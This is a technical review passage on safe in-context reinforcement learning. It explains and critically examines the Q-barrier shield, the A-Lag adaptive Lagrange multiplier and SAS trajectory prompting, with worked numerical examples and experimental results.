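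Running the teacher on the shifted layouts would give a useful comparison with the network. The teacher's program searches the center of the grid and, if it doesn't find the goal there, continues toward the edge. The recordings show this second stage less often, because in most of them the goal was near the center and the search ended there. If the teacher found goals at the edge and the network did not, the network would have learned from the training maps where to search, but only part of the rule for how to search.

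## Checking each action against the remaining budget

A policy that receives its remaining budget with every observation can still exceed it. Suppose an agent in SafeDarkRoom is allowed one more collision and stands next to a group of cells it has never entered. The network receives the number 1 as input and has learned some response to it, but no step in the computation compares the chosen action with that number. On a map unlike those in training, the response may be wrong, and the agent may enter the unknown cells even though doing so will probably cause several collisions.

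Kwon and colleagues designed the Q-barrier to check each action against the remaining budget before the agent takes it. The Q-barrier corrects a policy from SCARED, the trial-and-error method of Moeini and colleagues.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield is a component that checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that enforces rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the door never opens while the train is moving". The shield monitors only the learning algorithm's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way however complicated the algorithm is. However, it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

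*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework that restricts an agent to provably safe actions. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and its controller in a formal logic, and a software tool derives a monitor from this model to check each action.

Control barrier functions come from control engineering. The engineer chooses a function of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, then restricts the controls so that the function can't fall below zero. A system that starts in the safe region then stays there, which is called forward invariance. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, combined this restriction with a control objective in a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers can solve quickly. One application in *Control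 Barrier Functions* (2019) is a robot that has to walk across stepping stones. According to *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the word "barrier" comes from optimization, where a term added to a cost function keeps the solution away from undesirable regions.

These methods get their guarantees from a model of the system and its dangers. In SafeDarkRoom, that model would have to include the positions of the obstacles, which the agent doesn't know. The Q-barrier uses a learned prediction instead, so it works without a map, but its guarantee depends on the prediction's accuracy.

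### The parts of the network

A transformer called the shared encoder turns the history and the current state into a list of numbers. Two more networks, called projections, each turn this list into a new one. The policy uses one of the new lists to choose actions, and the safety components use the other, the world representation $z$.

One of these components is a latent dynamics model, which predicts the next world representation from $z$ and an action. "Latent" means that it predicts the network's internal numbers instead of the next observation. Additional outputs predict the reward and cost of the step. Training the model improves the encoder, because the model can predict that a certain step from the center leads to a collision only if the encoder preserves the record of an earlier collision there. The finished agent doesn't use the dynamics model to choose actions or plan ahead.

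The other component consists of four cost critics. Training moves their estimates toward the same kind of target as in DDPG, with cost in place of reward:

$$C_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{j} \hat Q_j(z_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $C_{t+1}$ is the cost of the step, $a'$ is an action that the policy would take next, and the maximum covers two randomly selected critics (slowly updated copies of them, to keep training stable). At the end of an episode the second term drops out, because the next episode has its own budget. The critics for reward continue across that boundary, which lets exploration pay off later.

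When the agent acts, the shield uses the highest of the four estimates, $\hat Q^+$. If the critics predict costs of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.6, it uses 2.6. The critics' estimates tend to differ where they have little data, so taking the maximum makes the agent more cautious there. Taking the maximum doesn't help if all four critics make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they learn from the same experience.

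Kwon and colleagues trained these components in the same run as the policy. Two additional losses pull the policy's representation toward the world representation and make the two change in similar ways from one step to the next. Because the Q-barrier is not simply added to a trained SCARED network, any comparison between the two reflects differences in training as well as the run-time check.

### The soft and hard rules

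The barrier of an action $a$ is the remaining budget minus the predicted future cost:

$$b(z_t, B_t, a) = B_t - \hat Q^+(z_t, a).$$

It is negative if the agent expects to overspend after taking this action. The soft rule multiplies the action's probability under the base policy $\pi$ by a factor that shrinks with the expected excess,

$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, \exp\bigl(-\max(0,\, -b(z_t,B_t,a))\bigr),$$

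and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The hard rule removes all actions with a negative barrier and rescales the rest. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the agent can choose among three actions:

| Action | Base probability | Predicted cost | Barrier | Weight in the soft rule | Soft rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
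| 1 | 0.6 | 5 | −2 | 0.6 × 0.135 = 0.081 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Actions 2 and 3 both fit the budget, so both rules keep the actions' original ratio of one to three, even though action 3 has a much lower predicted cost. The shield doesn't favor lower-cost actions among those that fit the budget.

If only 0.5 of the budget remains, none of the actions fit. The hard rule then always picks action 3, while the soft rule gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. These probabilities stay the same if the budget falls further, to 0 or −5, because each action's excess grows by the same amount and the rescaling cancels this increase. Once every action is over budget, the soft rule therefore becomes a cost penalty of fixed strength, and it can't react more strongly to an agent that has already overspent by a lot.

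For robots, which have infinitely many possible actions, the shield draws eight candidates from the base policy, gives them equal initial weights, and applies the rule to them. It can't choose any other action. If all eight candidates drive the robot forward at full speed, the shield can only choose the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The implemented rule is more lenient than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the comparison. With a factor of 1.5, the threshold in the example rises from 3 to 4.5. Action 1's predicted cost exceeds this threshold by only 0.5, so the action keeps a probability of 48% instead of 17%. An action with a predicted cost of 4.4 would pass without penalty, although the agent has only 3 left in its budget.

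### The two bounds

Kwon and colleagues proved that an action with a large enough barrier leaves the agent with an affordable action at the next step, up to certain errors. Write $\hat V(z)$ for the lowest predicted cost among the candidates in a situation, and $f$ for the latent dynamics model. The next budget is $B_{t+1} = B_t - C_{t+1}$. The margin after the step is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
B_{t+1} - \hat V(z_{t+1}) = {} & \bigl[B_t - \hat Q^+(z_t,a_t)\bigr] \\
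& + \bigl[\hat Q^+(z_t,a_t) - C_{t+1} - \hat V(f(z_t,a_t))\bigr] \\
& + \bigl[\hat V(f(z_t,a_t)) - \hat V(z_{t+1})\bigr].
\end{aligned}
$$

Everything that was added on the right also cancels there, so this is only a rearrangement. The first bracket is the barrier of the chosen action. The second is negative if the critic's prediction was lower than the cost of the step plus the lowest prediction at the next step. The size of this shortfall is the Bellman residual $\Delta_{\text{bell}}$, which is 0 if there is no shortfall. The third bracket comes from errors in the dynamics model. If the model's prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the critic's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in $z$, this bracket can't be lower than $-L\varepsilon$. The result is the one-step bound

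$$B_{t+1} - \hat V(z_{t+1}) \;\ge\; b(z_t,B_t,a_t) - \Delta_{\text{bell}} - L\varepsilon .$$

Action 3 in the example has a barrier of 2. Suppose it leads to a collision, so the budget falls from 3 to 2, and the lowest predicted cost at the next step is 0.7. The new margin is then 1.3. The critic predicted a cost of 1 but should have predicted at least 1.7, so the residual is 0.7. Assuming a perfect dynamics model, subtracting this residual from the original barrier of 2 also gives 1.3.

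If all errors were zero, an agent that only took actions with a nonnegative barrier would always have another such action available. This is the same idea as forward invariance in control barrier functions. But the bound holds for any critic, even a useless one, because a bad prediction increases the residual. One could also derive a bound without the dynamics model by comparing the critic's prediction directly with the cost and the actual next representation. That bound would be at least as tight, since the shield doesn't use the dynamics model when the agent acts.

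The bound for a whole episode adds up the one-step errors. It also needs a third term, the selection gap $\Delta_{\text{sel}}$, which is the difference between the predicted cost of the chosen action and the lowest predicted cost available. If the agent starts with at least one affordable action, the amount by which its total cost $G_c$ exceeds the budget $\delta$ satisfies

$$G_c - \delta \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(\Delta_{\text{sel},t} + \Delta_{\text{bell},t} + L\varepsilon\bigr).$$

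The selection gap alone can make this bound uninformative, even if the critic and the dynamics model are perfect. In the example with a budget of 3, the gaps of the three actions are 4, 2 and 0, so the soft rule has an average gap of 0.17 × 4 + 0.62 × 2 = 1.92. If all 30 steps of an episode were like this, the gaps would add up to about 58 with the soft rule and 45 with the hard rule. An agent can't have more than 30 collisions in 30 steps, so the bound would allow any outcome under either rule.

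Neither bound certifies that an agent is safe on a new task, because nobody knows the error terms before the agent acts. The first bound also covers only the next step, and it measures the new margin with the same critic, which may be wrong. Kwon and colleagues state that the episode bound doesn't by itself guarantee that the agent stays within budget, and they describe their error measurements as diagnostics, not safety certificates. The proofs also use the original barrier, whereas the deployed rule first enlarges the remaining budget.

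Hidden obstacles can also push the actual cost above a perfectly calibrated prediction. Suppose the agent enters an unexplored cell that has a 31% chance of containing an obstacle, and expects no cost after that. A perfectly calibrated critic predicts 0.31. If there is an obstacle, the cost is 1 and the residual is 0.69. The bound requires predictions at least as high as the actual cost, but the critics are trained to predict something closer to an average. Taking the highest of four estimates raises the prediction somewhat, but doesn't turn it into an upper limit.

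### Testing the assumptions

Kwon and colleagues measured the errors on 50 test tasks per environment, using the soft rule. The table shows the averages. The third column is how much the dynamics model's error changes the lowest predicted cost at the next step, and the fifth is the share of steps without a Bellman residual. All the numbers except this share depend on the networks' internal scales and don't translate directly into collisions.

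| Environment | Error of the dynamics model | Resulting change in predicted cost | Sensitivity of the critic | Steps without a residual | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.0025 | 0.360 | 228.8 | 72.2% | 67.19 |
| Point | 0.0077 | 0.085 | 14.1 | 89.8% | 0.25 |
| Car | 0.0091 | 0.097 | 13.1 | 89.8% | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0460 | 0.043 | 0.9 | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| Ant | 0.0048 | 0.051 | 10.4 | 89.9% | 0.72 |

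SafeDarkRoom has the most accurate dynamics model but by far the most sensitive critic, so tiny errors in the representation greatly change the predicted cost. The sensitivity is a ratio with the dynamics model's error in the denominator, so it can get very large when that error is small. Kwon and colleagues therefore prefer the direct measurement in the third column, but SafeDarkRoom has the highest value there too. The Q-barrier still performs very well in this environment, so the assumptions behind the bounds don't seem to explain when it works.

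The dynamics model has its largest error in HalfCheetah, which Kwon and colleagues offer as a plausible explanation for the excessive caution they found there. Their other measurements don't support this explanation well. The HalfCheetah critic is so insensitive that the error changes predicted cost less than in any other environment, at least on the networks' internal scales. The residual also captures only predictions that are too low, while excessive caution would come from predictions that are too high.

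They also tested whether using the highest of the four estimates instead of their average reduces the residual. The share of steps without a residual rose from 78.6% to 89.8% in Car and from 66.7% to 72.2% in SafeDarkRoom, but fell from 93.2% to 89.8% in Point and from 72.8% to 70.5% in HalfCheetah. The share can fall because the residual compares the predictions for the current step and the next, and taking the maximum raises both.

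### Results against SCARED

In the main experiment, Kwon and colleagues compared the soft rule with SCARED on 100 test tasks per environment, with budgets from the whole range.

The improvement was largest in SafeDarkRoom and Ant. In SafeDarkRoom, the average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and the average cost per episode fell from 1.66 to 0.87. Ant's return rose from 248 to 324 while its cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34.

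In the navigation tasks, the Q-barrier agent incurred more cost than SCARED at first, but also earned more return. Its cost was lower than SCARED's from the second episode onward with the Car robot and from the third with the Point robot. Over those later episodes, its cost averaged 2.37 compared with SCARED's 2.95 for Car, and 2.99 compared with 4.0 for Point. These averages exclude the early episodes, when its cost was higher. When Kwon and colleagues varied the budget and averaged over whole deployments, the reduction was only about 1% for Car and 2% for Point. These smaller figures are more relevant because early costs matter for safety.

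On HalfCheetah, cost fell by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, but return fell by 39%, from 253 to 154. Such a low cost may be necessary when the budget is near 0, but the average budget in this test was 2.5, and SCARED's average cost was already below that.

SCARED's average cost was also well below the average budget in the other environments. In SafeDarkRoom, for instance, it was 1.66 with an average budget of 8. The experiment therefore shows a better combination of return and cost, but not how often episodes exceeded their budgets. In the later A-Lag paper, Kwon and colleagues criticize earlier work, including their own, for relying on average cost.

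### How much the run-time check contributes

The Q-barrier changes both the training and the choice of actions. To separate the contributions, Kwon and colleagues removed individual components in SafeDarkRoom:

| Version | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full Q-barrier, four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Two critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| One critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Barrier without dynamics learning | 0.770 | 1.747 |
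| Dynamics learning without barrier | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |

Without the barrier, dynamics learning still produces about two-thirds of the gain in return, but it increases cost. Cost falls only when the two are combined, presumably because the barrier needs a critic that can distinguish hazardous cells from free ones, and dynamics learning gives the critic a better representation for this.

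Kwon and colleagues also compared the barrier with a simpler rule that penalizes predicted cost regardless of the budget. They trained one network with each rule, without dynamics learning, and then varied the strength of the rule at test time. At the normal strength of 1, the barrier had a higher return than the penalty (0.769 vs. 0.633) and a lower cost (1.750 vs. 1.833). This fits the idea that a penalty makes an agent too cautious when it has plenty of budget left.

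But when they reduced the strength of both rules to 0.1, the returns were 0.780 and 0.647, so the difference between them was almost unchanged. A rule this weak hardly affects which actions the agent takes, so most of the difference must come from training with the barrier, not from applying it on the test map. Raising the barrier's strength from 0.1 to 1 reduced cost by only about 4%. Higher settings had a clear effect. At a strength of 5, the barrier's cost fell to 1.057, but its return also fell, to 0.382. The full model may benefit more from the run-time check because its critic is better, but Kwon and colleagues didn't report the same test for it.

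For the robots, Kwon and colleagues recorded how often at least one candidate action passed the barrier while the agent was still within its budget. With a single candidate, this is the share of the base policy's own actions that pass, which was 99.9% for Point and 99.5% for Car. A Point episode has 75 decisions, so the shield would reject about one action every 13 episodes. Such rare corrections can hardly explain the lower costs in navigation, which probably come from the additional training losses that gave the Q-barrier agent a different policy.

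For Ant, 97.1% of actions passed the check, so about six failed in an episode of 200 steps. For HalfCheetah, 78.5% passed and about 43 failed. The shield could therefore have a real effect on these running robots, but no test compares them with and without the barrier.

### More candidates, and soft against hard

For HalfCheetah, drawing 16 candidate actions instead of one raised the share of decisions with an acceptable candidate only from 78.5% to 79.5%. In the other fifth or so, the critic predicted that every candidate would exceed the remaining budget. In some of these cases the budget was near zero, which almost no prediction can satisfy. Still, the agent's actual cost averaged only 0.35, which suggests that the critic often predicts too much cost. Such overestimates would explain the robot's caution more directly than the dynamics model's error does.

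Kwon and colleagues also compared performance with 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. The number made little difference in navigation, as expected if almost every candidate passes. For the running robots, larger sets tended to increase both return and cost. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a larger set makes it easier to find safe actions with a high return, but neither rule prefers actions with a high return. With an accurate critic, a larger set should if anything reduce cost, because it gives the shield more chances to find an action that fits the remaining budget. The increase in cost is another sign that predicted and actual cost don't match well for these robots. The main experiments used eight candidates in every environment.

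The soft and hard rules performed similarly in most environments. In SafeDarkRoom, the hard rule had a slightly lower cost and return. The similarity is unsurprising, since the soft rule seldom picks an action that the hard rule would forbid. Kwon and colleagues found that the executed action failed the check in 1.6% of decisions in SafeDarkRoom, 1.3% for Point, 2.0% for Car and 4.5% for Ant.

For HalfCheetah it was 25.8%, mostly in situations where no candidate passed. In those situations, the soft rule still spreads its choice over several actions, while the hard rule takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The hard rule had a higher cost than the soft rule here, even though it is stricter, and also a higher return. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to small prediction errors that push actions across the threshold, which affect the hard rule more because it either allows an action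 or forbids it. They chose the soft rule for their main experiments because its probabilities change gradually.

### Longer deployments

The Q-barrier's performance also depends on how long the training histories are. In SafeDarkRoom, Kwon and colleagues compared a network trained on histories of 300 steps (about 10 episodes) with the usual network, trained on histories of 1,500 steps (about 50 episodes). At episode 10, the short-history network did better, with a return of 0.834 and a cost of 1.148, compared with 0.751 and 2.384 for the usual network. By episode 50, the short-history network's return had fallen to 0.532 and its cost had risen to 4.664, while the usual network had reached a return of 0.980 at a cost of 0.617.

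Limiting the input to the length used in training doesn't solve this problem. Kwon and colleagues ran the Point and Car robots for 100 episodes and always gave the network only the latest 1,500 steps, about 20 episodes:

| Robot | Episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 20 | 0.642 | 1.736 |
| Point | 100 | 0.339 | 11.546 |
| Car | 20 | 0.911 | 1.445 |
| Car | 50 | 0.039 | 0.203 |
| Car | 100 | 0.045 | 2.343 |

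A likely cause is that after episode 20 the window no longer includes the start of the deployment. Training histories started with an agent exploring a new map, so a history that begins partway through is unfamiliar input for the network. The Car robot's low cost at episode 50 doesn't show that it was safe, because by then it almost never reached the goal. A shield can't correct this kind of failure, because it can make costly actions less likely but can't make an agent head for the goal again.

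## Adjusting caution from observed costs and imagined trajectories

The Q-barrier depends on predicted cost. If its critics miss the hazards on a new map, the agent goes over budget in the first episode, and the rule doesn't become stricter in the second. A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian), which Kwon and colleagues proposed in their later paper, penalizes actions with a high predicted cost and increases the penalty after an episode that exceeded the budget. This is the adjustable penalty from PPO-Lagrangian, applied on the test task instead of in training.

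### Repricing actions

A-Lag adds one layer, called the cost head, to Safe AD's network, which is trained on the two-phase teacher's recordings. For each action, the cost head predicts the cost of the next step only, whereas the Q-barrier's critics predict the total cost of the rest of the episode. Training fits the cost head to the recorded costs, and the loss for this head doesn't update the rest of the network.

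Write $u$ for the network's internal summary of the record and the current state, $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, $\hat c$ for the predicted cost and $\lambda$ for the Lagrange multiplier. The agent then draws its actions from

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid u) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a \mid u)\, e^{-\lambda\, \hat c(u,a)} .$$

Suppose the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, with predicted costs of 2 and 0. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the first action's weight falls to 0.7 × 0.449 = 0.314 and the second stays at 0.3. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49.

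The head divides costs by their standard deviation in the training data, so a predicted cost of 2 doesn't mean two collisions. If 5% of recorded steps in SafeDarkRoom were collisions, the standard deviation would be 0.22 and a certain collision would have a predicted cost of 4.6. A multiplier of 0.4 would cut that action's weight by 84%.

After episode $k$, A-Lag compares the episode's actual cost $G_c(\tau_k)$ with the budget $\delta$:

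$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\Bigl(\lambda_{\max},\; \max\Bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - \delta}{B_{\max}}\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

$B_{\max}$ is the highest budget in the environment's range, and $\eta$ is the step size. In SafeDarkRoom, $B_{\max}$ is 15 and $\eta$ is 1. With a budget of 5, an episode cost of 11 raises the multiplier from 0 to 6/15 = 0.4. If the next episode costs 3, the multiplier falls by 2/15 to about 0.27. The multiplier starts at 0 in every deployment, so the first episode has no correction.

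The multiplier comes down more slowly when the budget is small. With a budget of 1, an episode cost of 7 also raises it to 0.4, but an episode without collisions lowers it by only 1/15, so it takes six such episodes to get back to 0. With a budget of 15, one collision-free episode is enough. A running robot with a budget of 0 never becomes less cautious, because its cost can't be below its budget.

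### Continuous actions

For the robots, the policy gives each part of the action a normal distribution with mean $\mu_d$ and variance $v_d$. The cost head predicts a quadratic function,

$$\hat c(u,A) = b + \sum_d \bigl(g_d A_d + \tfrac12 \kappa_d A_d^2\bigr), \qquad \kappa_d \ge 0,$$

where $b$, $g_d$ and $\kappa_d$ depend on $u$. Multiplying a normal density by the exponential of such a function gives another normal density, with

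$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/v_d + \lambda\kappa_d}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\mu_d/v_d - \lambda g_d}{1/v_d + \lambda\kappa_d}.$$

If a throttle command has mean 0.8 and variance 0.25, and $g = 0.4$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, then the new variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 and the new mean is (3.2 − 0.8)/5 = 0.48, so the robot accelerates less. If the original variance had been 0.01, the mean would have dropped only to 0.784, because the multiplier has little influence on a policy with low variance.

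The correction takes little compute with this formula, but the formula limits what the cost head can express. Because $\kappa_d$ can't be negative, the predicted cost along each action dimension can dip in the middle but can't peak there. The head therefore can't represent a hazard straight ahead with free passage on both sides. It also adds up a separate cost for each dimension, so it can't predict that high speed is dangerous only at certain steering angles.

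The term $b$ is the same for every action, so it cancels out. This probably matters for HalfCheetah and Ant, where one motor command changes the robot's speed only slightly, so most of the next step's cost depends on how fast the robot is already running. The multiplier can't affect that part of the cost.

### Predicted cost falls, actual cost may not

Kwon and colleagues show that A-Lag's policy is the best compromise between two aims. Among all action distributions $\pi$, it alone minimizes

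$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c],$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ departs from the original policy. A larger multiplier accepts a larger departure in exchange for a lower predicted cost.

They also prove that raising the multiplier can't raise the expected predicted cost if the record stays the same. For a finite set of actions, define

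$$Z = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}, \quad N = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \hat c(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}, \quad M = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \hat c(a)^2 e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)} .$$

The expected predicted cost is $N/Z$, and the expected squared predicted cost is $M/Z$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives $Z' = -N$ and $N' = -M$, so by the quotient rule

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\frac{N}{Z} = \frac{-MZ + N^2}{Z^2} = -\Bigl[\frac{M}{Z} - \Bigl(\frac{N}{Z}\Bigr)^2\Bigr] = -\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat c) \le 0 .$$

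The same argument works for normal distributions, with integrals in place of sums. In the example with two actions, the expected predicted cost falls from 1.4 to 1.02. If all actions have the same predicted cost, the variance is 0 and the multiplier has no effect. This may happen when an agent is surrounded by unexplored cells.

An episode's actual cost can still rise because different actions lead to different places. Suppose one route to the goal starts with an obstacle and is then clear, while another starts with a free cell and then crosses three obstacles. Because A-Lag looks only one step ahead, it shifts probability toward the second route, which leads to three collisions instead of one. A cautious agent may also need longer to find the goal and so take more steps among hazards. Kwon and colleagues found that larger fixed multipliers sometimes increased the share of episodes over budget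 on the navigation tasks used for training.

The predictions can also be wrong. The cost head learns only from actions in the recordings, and the teacher's search in SafeDarkRoom never repeats a move that led to a collision. Examples of entering a known obstacle must therefore come mostly from the weaker expert's random moves, so the head may have little data on the mistake it should prevent.

### Whether the multiplier counts as in-context learning

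A-Lag keeps the network's weights fixed, but it updates a multiplier that controls behavior, and the update has the form of a gradient step on the Lagrangian. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines the field by adaptation through the context rather than through gradient updates to the weights. A-Lag adapts through both its context and the multiplier.

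The multiplier is arguably part of the context. It depends only on the costs of past episodes, so anyone with the full record can recompute it, and the network and the update rule together form one fixed function from record to action. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) took a similar view of an earlier method, treating the multiplier as part of the agent's state and updating it while the trained policy stays fixed.

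In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a place between them. No fixed weighting of the three goals guarantees this behavior. If the multiplier keeps changing the weights, the neglected region becomes more valuable until the agent goes there, so the agent alternates between the regions.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' policy receives the multiplier as an input and trains on many values of it. Kwon and colleagues trained A-Lag's network with the multiplier fixed at 0, so its training data included no records produced by reweighted actions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also proved that their agent meets its requirements on average in the long run, assuming the policy is optimal for every multiplier. That proof doesn't cover A-Lag, which only reweights a fixed policy, caps the multiplier and runs for 10 to 50 episodes.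 It also guarantees only a long-run average, which is weaker than keeping every episode within budget.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the learning takes place in the network's forward pass. A-Lag's update doesn't qualify because it is a hand-written line of code outside the network. It seems most accurate to call A-Lag adaptation without weight updates and to reserve "in-context learning" for what the network does with its record. Measuring how much each contributes requires running the same network with the multiplier held at 0.

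### Results against Safe AD

Kwon and colleagues did this on the test tasks, with three training runs per method. The table gives the return (or, in navigation, the success rate) over the last three episodes and the mean cost per episode.

| Environment | Return, Safe AD | Return, A-Lag at λ = 0 | Return, A-Lag | Cost, Safe AD | Cost, A-Lag at λ = 0 | Cost, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
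| Point navigation | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 10.20 | 9.69 |
| Car navigation | 0.489 | 0.506 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 14.28 | 11.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 220.9 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.59 |
| Ant | 350.9 | 289.0 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 3.54 | 4.08 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in all except HalfCheetah. The return was 18% lower in Ant (286 versus 351), the largest loss, and 5 to 7% lower in SafeDarkRoom and navigation.

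With the multiplier at 0, A-Lag should be equivalent to Safe AD, since the cost head doesn't affect the policy's training objective. Any difference between the two then comes from variation between training runs, and in Ant this variation is larger than the multiplier's effect. Before the multiplier was turned on, A-Lag's return in Ant was already 62 lower than Safe AD's and its cost was 2.01 lower. Turning on the multiplier raised the cost by 0.54, so A-Lag's lower cost in Ant is due to training variation.

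The evidence for the method is strongest with the Car robot, where the multiplier lowered cost by 2.48, most of the total difference from Safe AD, but also reduced the success rate from 51% to 46%. In SafeDarkRoom, the multiplier accounts for about half of a much smaller cost reduction. It also lowered cost slightly for HalfCheetah and the Point robot, but Kwon and colleagues draw no conclusion from the small differences with the Point robot because every method's success rate there was so low.

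The next table lists the change in mean cost for each of the three training runs.

| Environment | A-Lag minus Safe AD | A-Lag minus the same network at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | −0.57, +0.09, −0.73 | −0.17, −0.16, −0.24 |
| Point navigation | −0.12, −1.79, +0.87 | −1.16, −0.63, +0.27 |
| Car navigation | −2.60, −3.79, −2.52 | −1.23, −3.35, −2.83 |
| HalfCheetah | +0.34, −0.40, −0.28 | −0.06, −0.21, −0.62 |
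| Ant | −0.65, −1.10, −2.68 | −0.06, +0.22, +1.45 |

The multiplier lowered cost in every run in SafeDarkRoom, Car and HalfCheetah. Cost increased in Ant, mostly because of a single run. Kwon and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the multiplier's effect on cost by resampling the test tasks. The intervals are entirely below zero in the first three environments and entirely above zero in Ant. They don't include the variation from retraining, for which there are only three runs.

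### Adaptive or merely stricter

A constant penalty would also lower predicted cost, so the experiments need to show that adjusting the multiplier helps. Kwon and colleagues tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They set A-Lag's maximum multiplier to the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75% of its uncorrected level: 1 in SafeDarkRoom, 10 for Car and HalfCheetah, and 30 for Point and Ant. They used the same test to choose a fixed multiplier for comparison, looking for one that reduced budget violations without clearly reducing return. No value did both for Car, so they used the one that came closest.

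In SafeDarkRoom, the fixed multiplier of 0.3 performed nearly as well as the adaptive one, with a return of 0.831 against 0.832 and a cost of 3.47 against 3.45. The adaptive multiplier had a lower cost for Car (11.80 against 13.29), Point (9.69 against 10.17) and HalfCheetah (3.59 against 3.94), but a higher cost for Ant (4.08 against 3.49).

On the training tasks, the average adaptive multiplier peaked at 25 to 46% of its maximum. For Car, Point and HalfCheetah, that peak is well above the fixed value, so the lower costs there may come from a heavier penalty rather than its timing. Testing a fixed multiplier equal to the adaptive one's average would settle this, but Kwon and colleagues didn't.

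The results also depend on the recorded histories used for training. Kwon and colleagues retrained both methods with half as many histories per task and varied the share from the teacher's stronger expert across five levels, from 0 to 100%. A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of the 25 combinations of environment and share. If each combination were a fair coin toss, A-Lag would have the lower cost in 16 or more about 11% of the time. When all the histories came from the stronger expert, A-Lag had a lower cost and a lower return than Safe AD in all five environments. When none did, its cost in Ant was 18.95, about three times Safe AD's 6.15. A-Lag's lower cost in all five environments is therefore a result for one particular data mixture.

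### Prompts from imagined trajectories

A-Lag becomes more cautious only after an agent has gone over budget. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) presents SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety), which tries to make the agent safer before it acts. The agent imagines several ways the episode might go, selects a short segment from one, and places it in its own context as a prompt, without changing its weights.

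SAS works with a Decision Transformer (DT), which predicts actions from recent steps and a desired return, or with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which also takes a cost budget. Han and colleagues added a component that predicts the next state, so the network can propose an action, predict the resulting state, and continue from there without acting in the real environment.

To judge these imagined trajectories, SAS measures how familiar each step is. It estimates $\hat\rho(s,a)$, which indicates how often the policy would visit state $s$ and take action $a$ there, with later visits counting for less. The energy of the step is

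$$E(s,a) = -\log \hat\rho(s,a).$$

An estimate of 0.1 gives an energy of 2.3, and 0.001 gives 6.9. Low energy is supposed to indicate safety. The training data come largely from experts who avoid hazards, so unusual steps are more likely to be dangerous. SAS doesn't use cost to select its prompts.

The Lyapunov condition comes from control theory. A Lyapunov function is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The height of a ball rolling down into a bowl has this property, and it shows that the ball can't climb out. Han and colleagues define their function as

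$$G(s,a) = \min_\pi \max_{t'} E\bigl(s_{t'}, \pi(s_{t'})\bigr) - E(s,a).$$

The first term is the lowest peak energy that any available policy achieves over a trajectory. A step satisfies the condition if $G(s_t,a_t) > 0$ and $G(s_t,a_t) \ge G(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$.

Suppose the lowest peak is 5 and an imagined trajectory has energies of 2, 3 and 4. Then $G$ is 3, 2 and 1, and the condition holds although the agent is moving toward less familiar steps. If the energies instead fall from 4 to 2, $G$ rises and the second part of the condition fails, although the agent is moving toward more familiar steps. These results are the reverse of what the method needs, and they conflict with Han and colleagues' map of a test environment, where high values of $G$ mark the unsafe regions. Reversing the sign of $G$ would fix the second part of the condition, but the first part would then reject familiar steps.

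The first stage of the algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it uses the energy directly. It generates five imagined trajectories from the starting state and picks the one whose highest energy is lowest. If the peaks are 6, 4, 9, 7 and 8, it picks the second trajectory and copies the five steps that lead up to its peak. The second stage generates five more imagined trajectories with this segment as the prompt, picks the one in which the most steps satisfy the second part of the condition, and again copies the five steps before its peak. The agent then acts in the real environment with this final prompt in its context.

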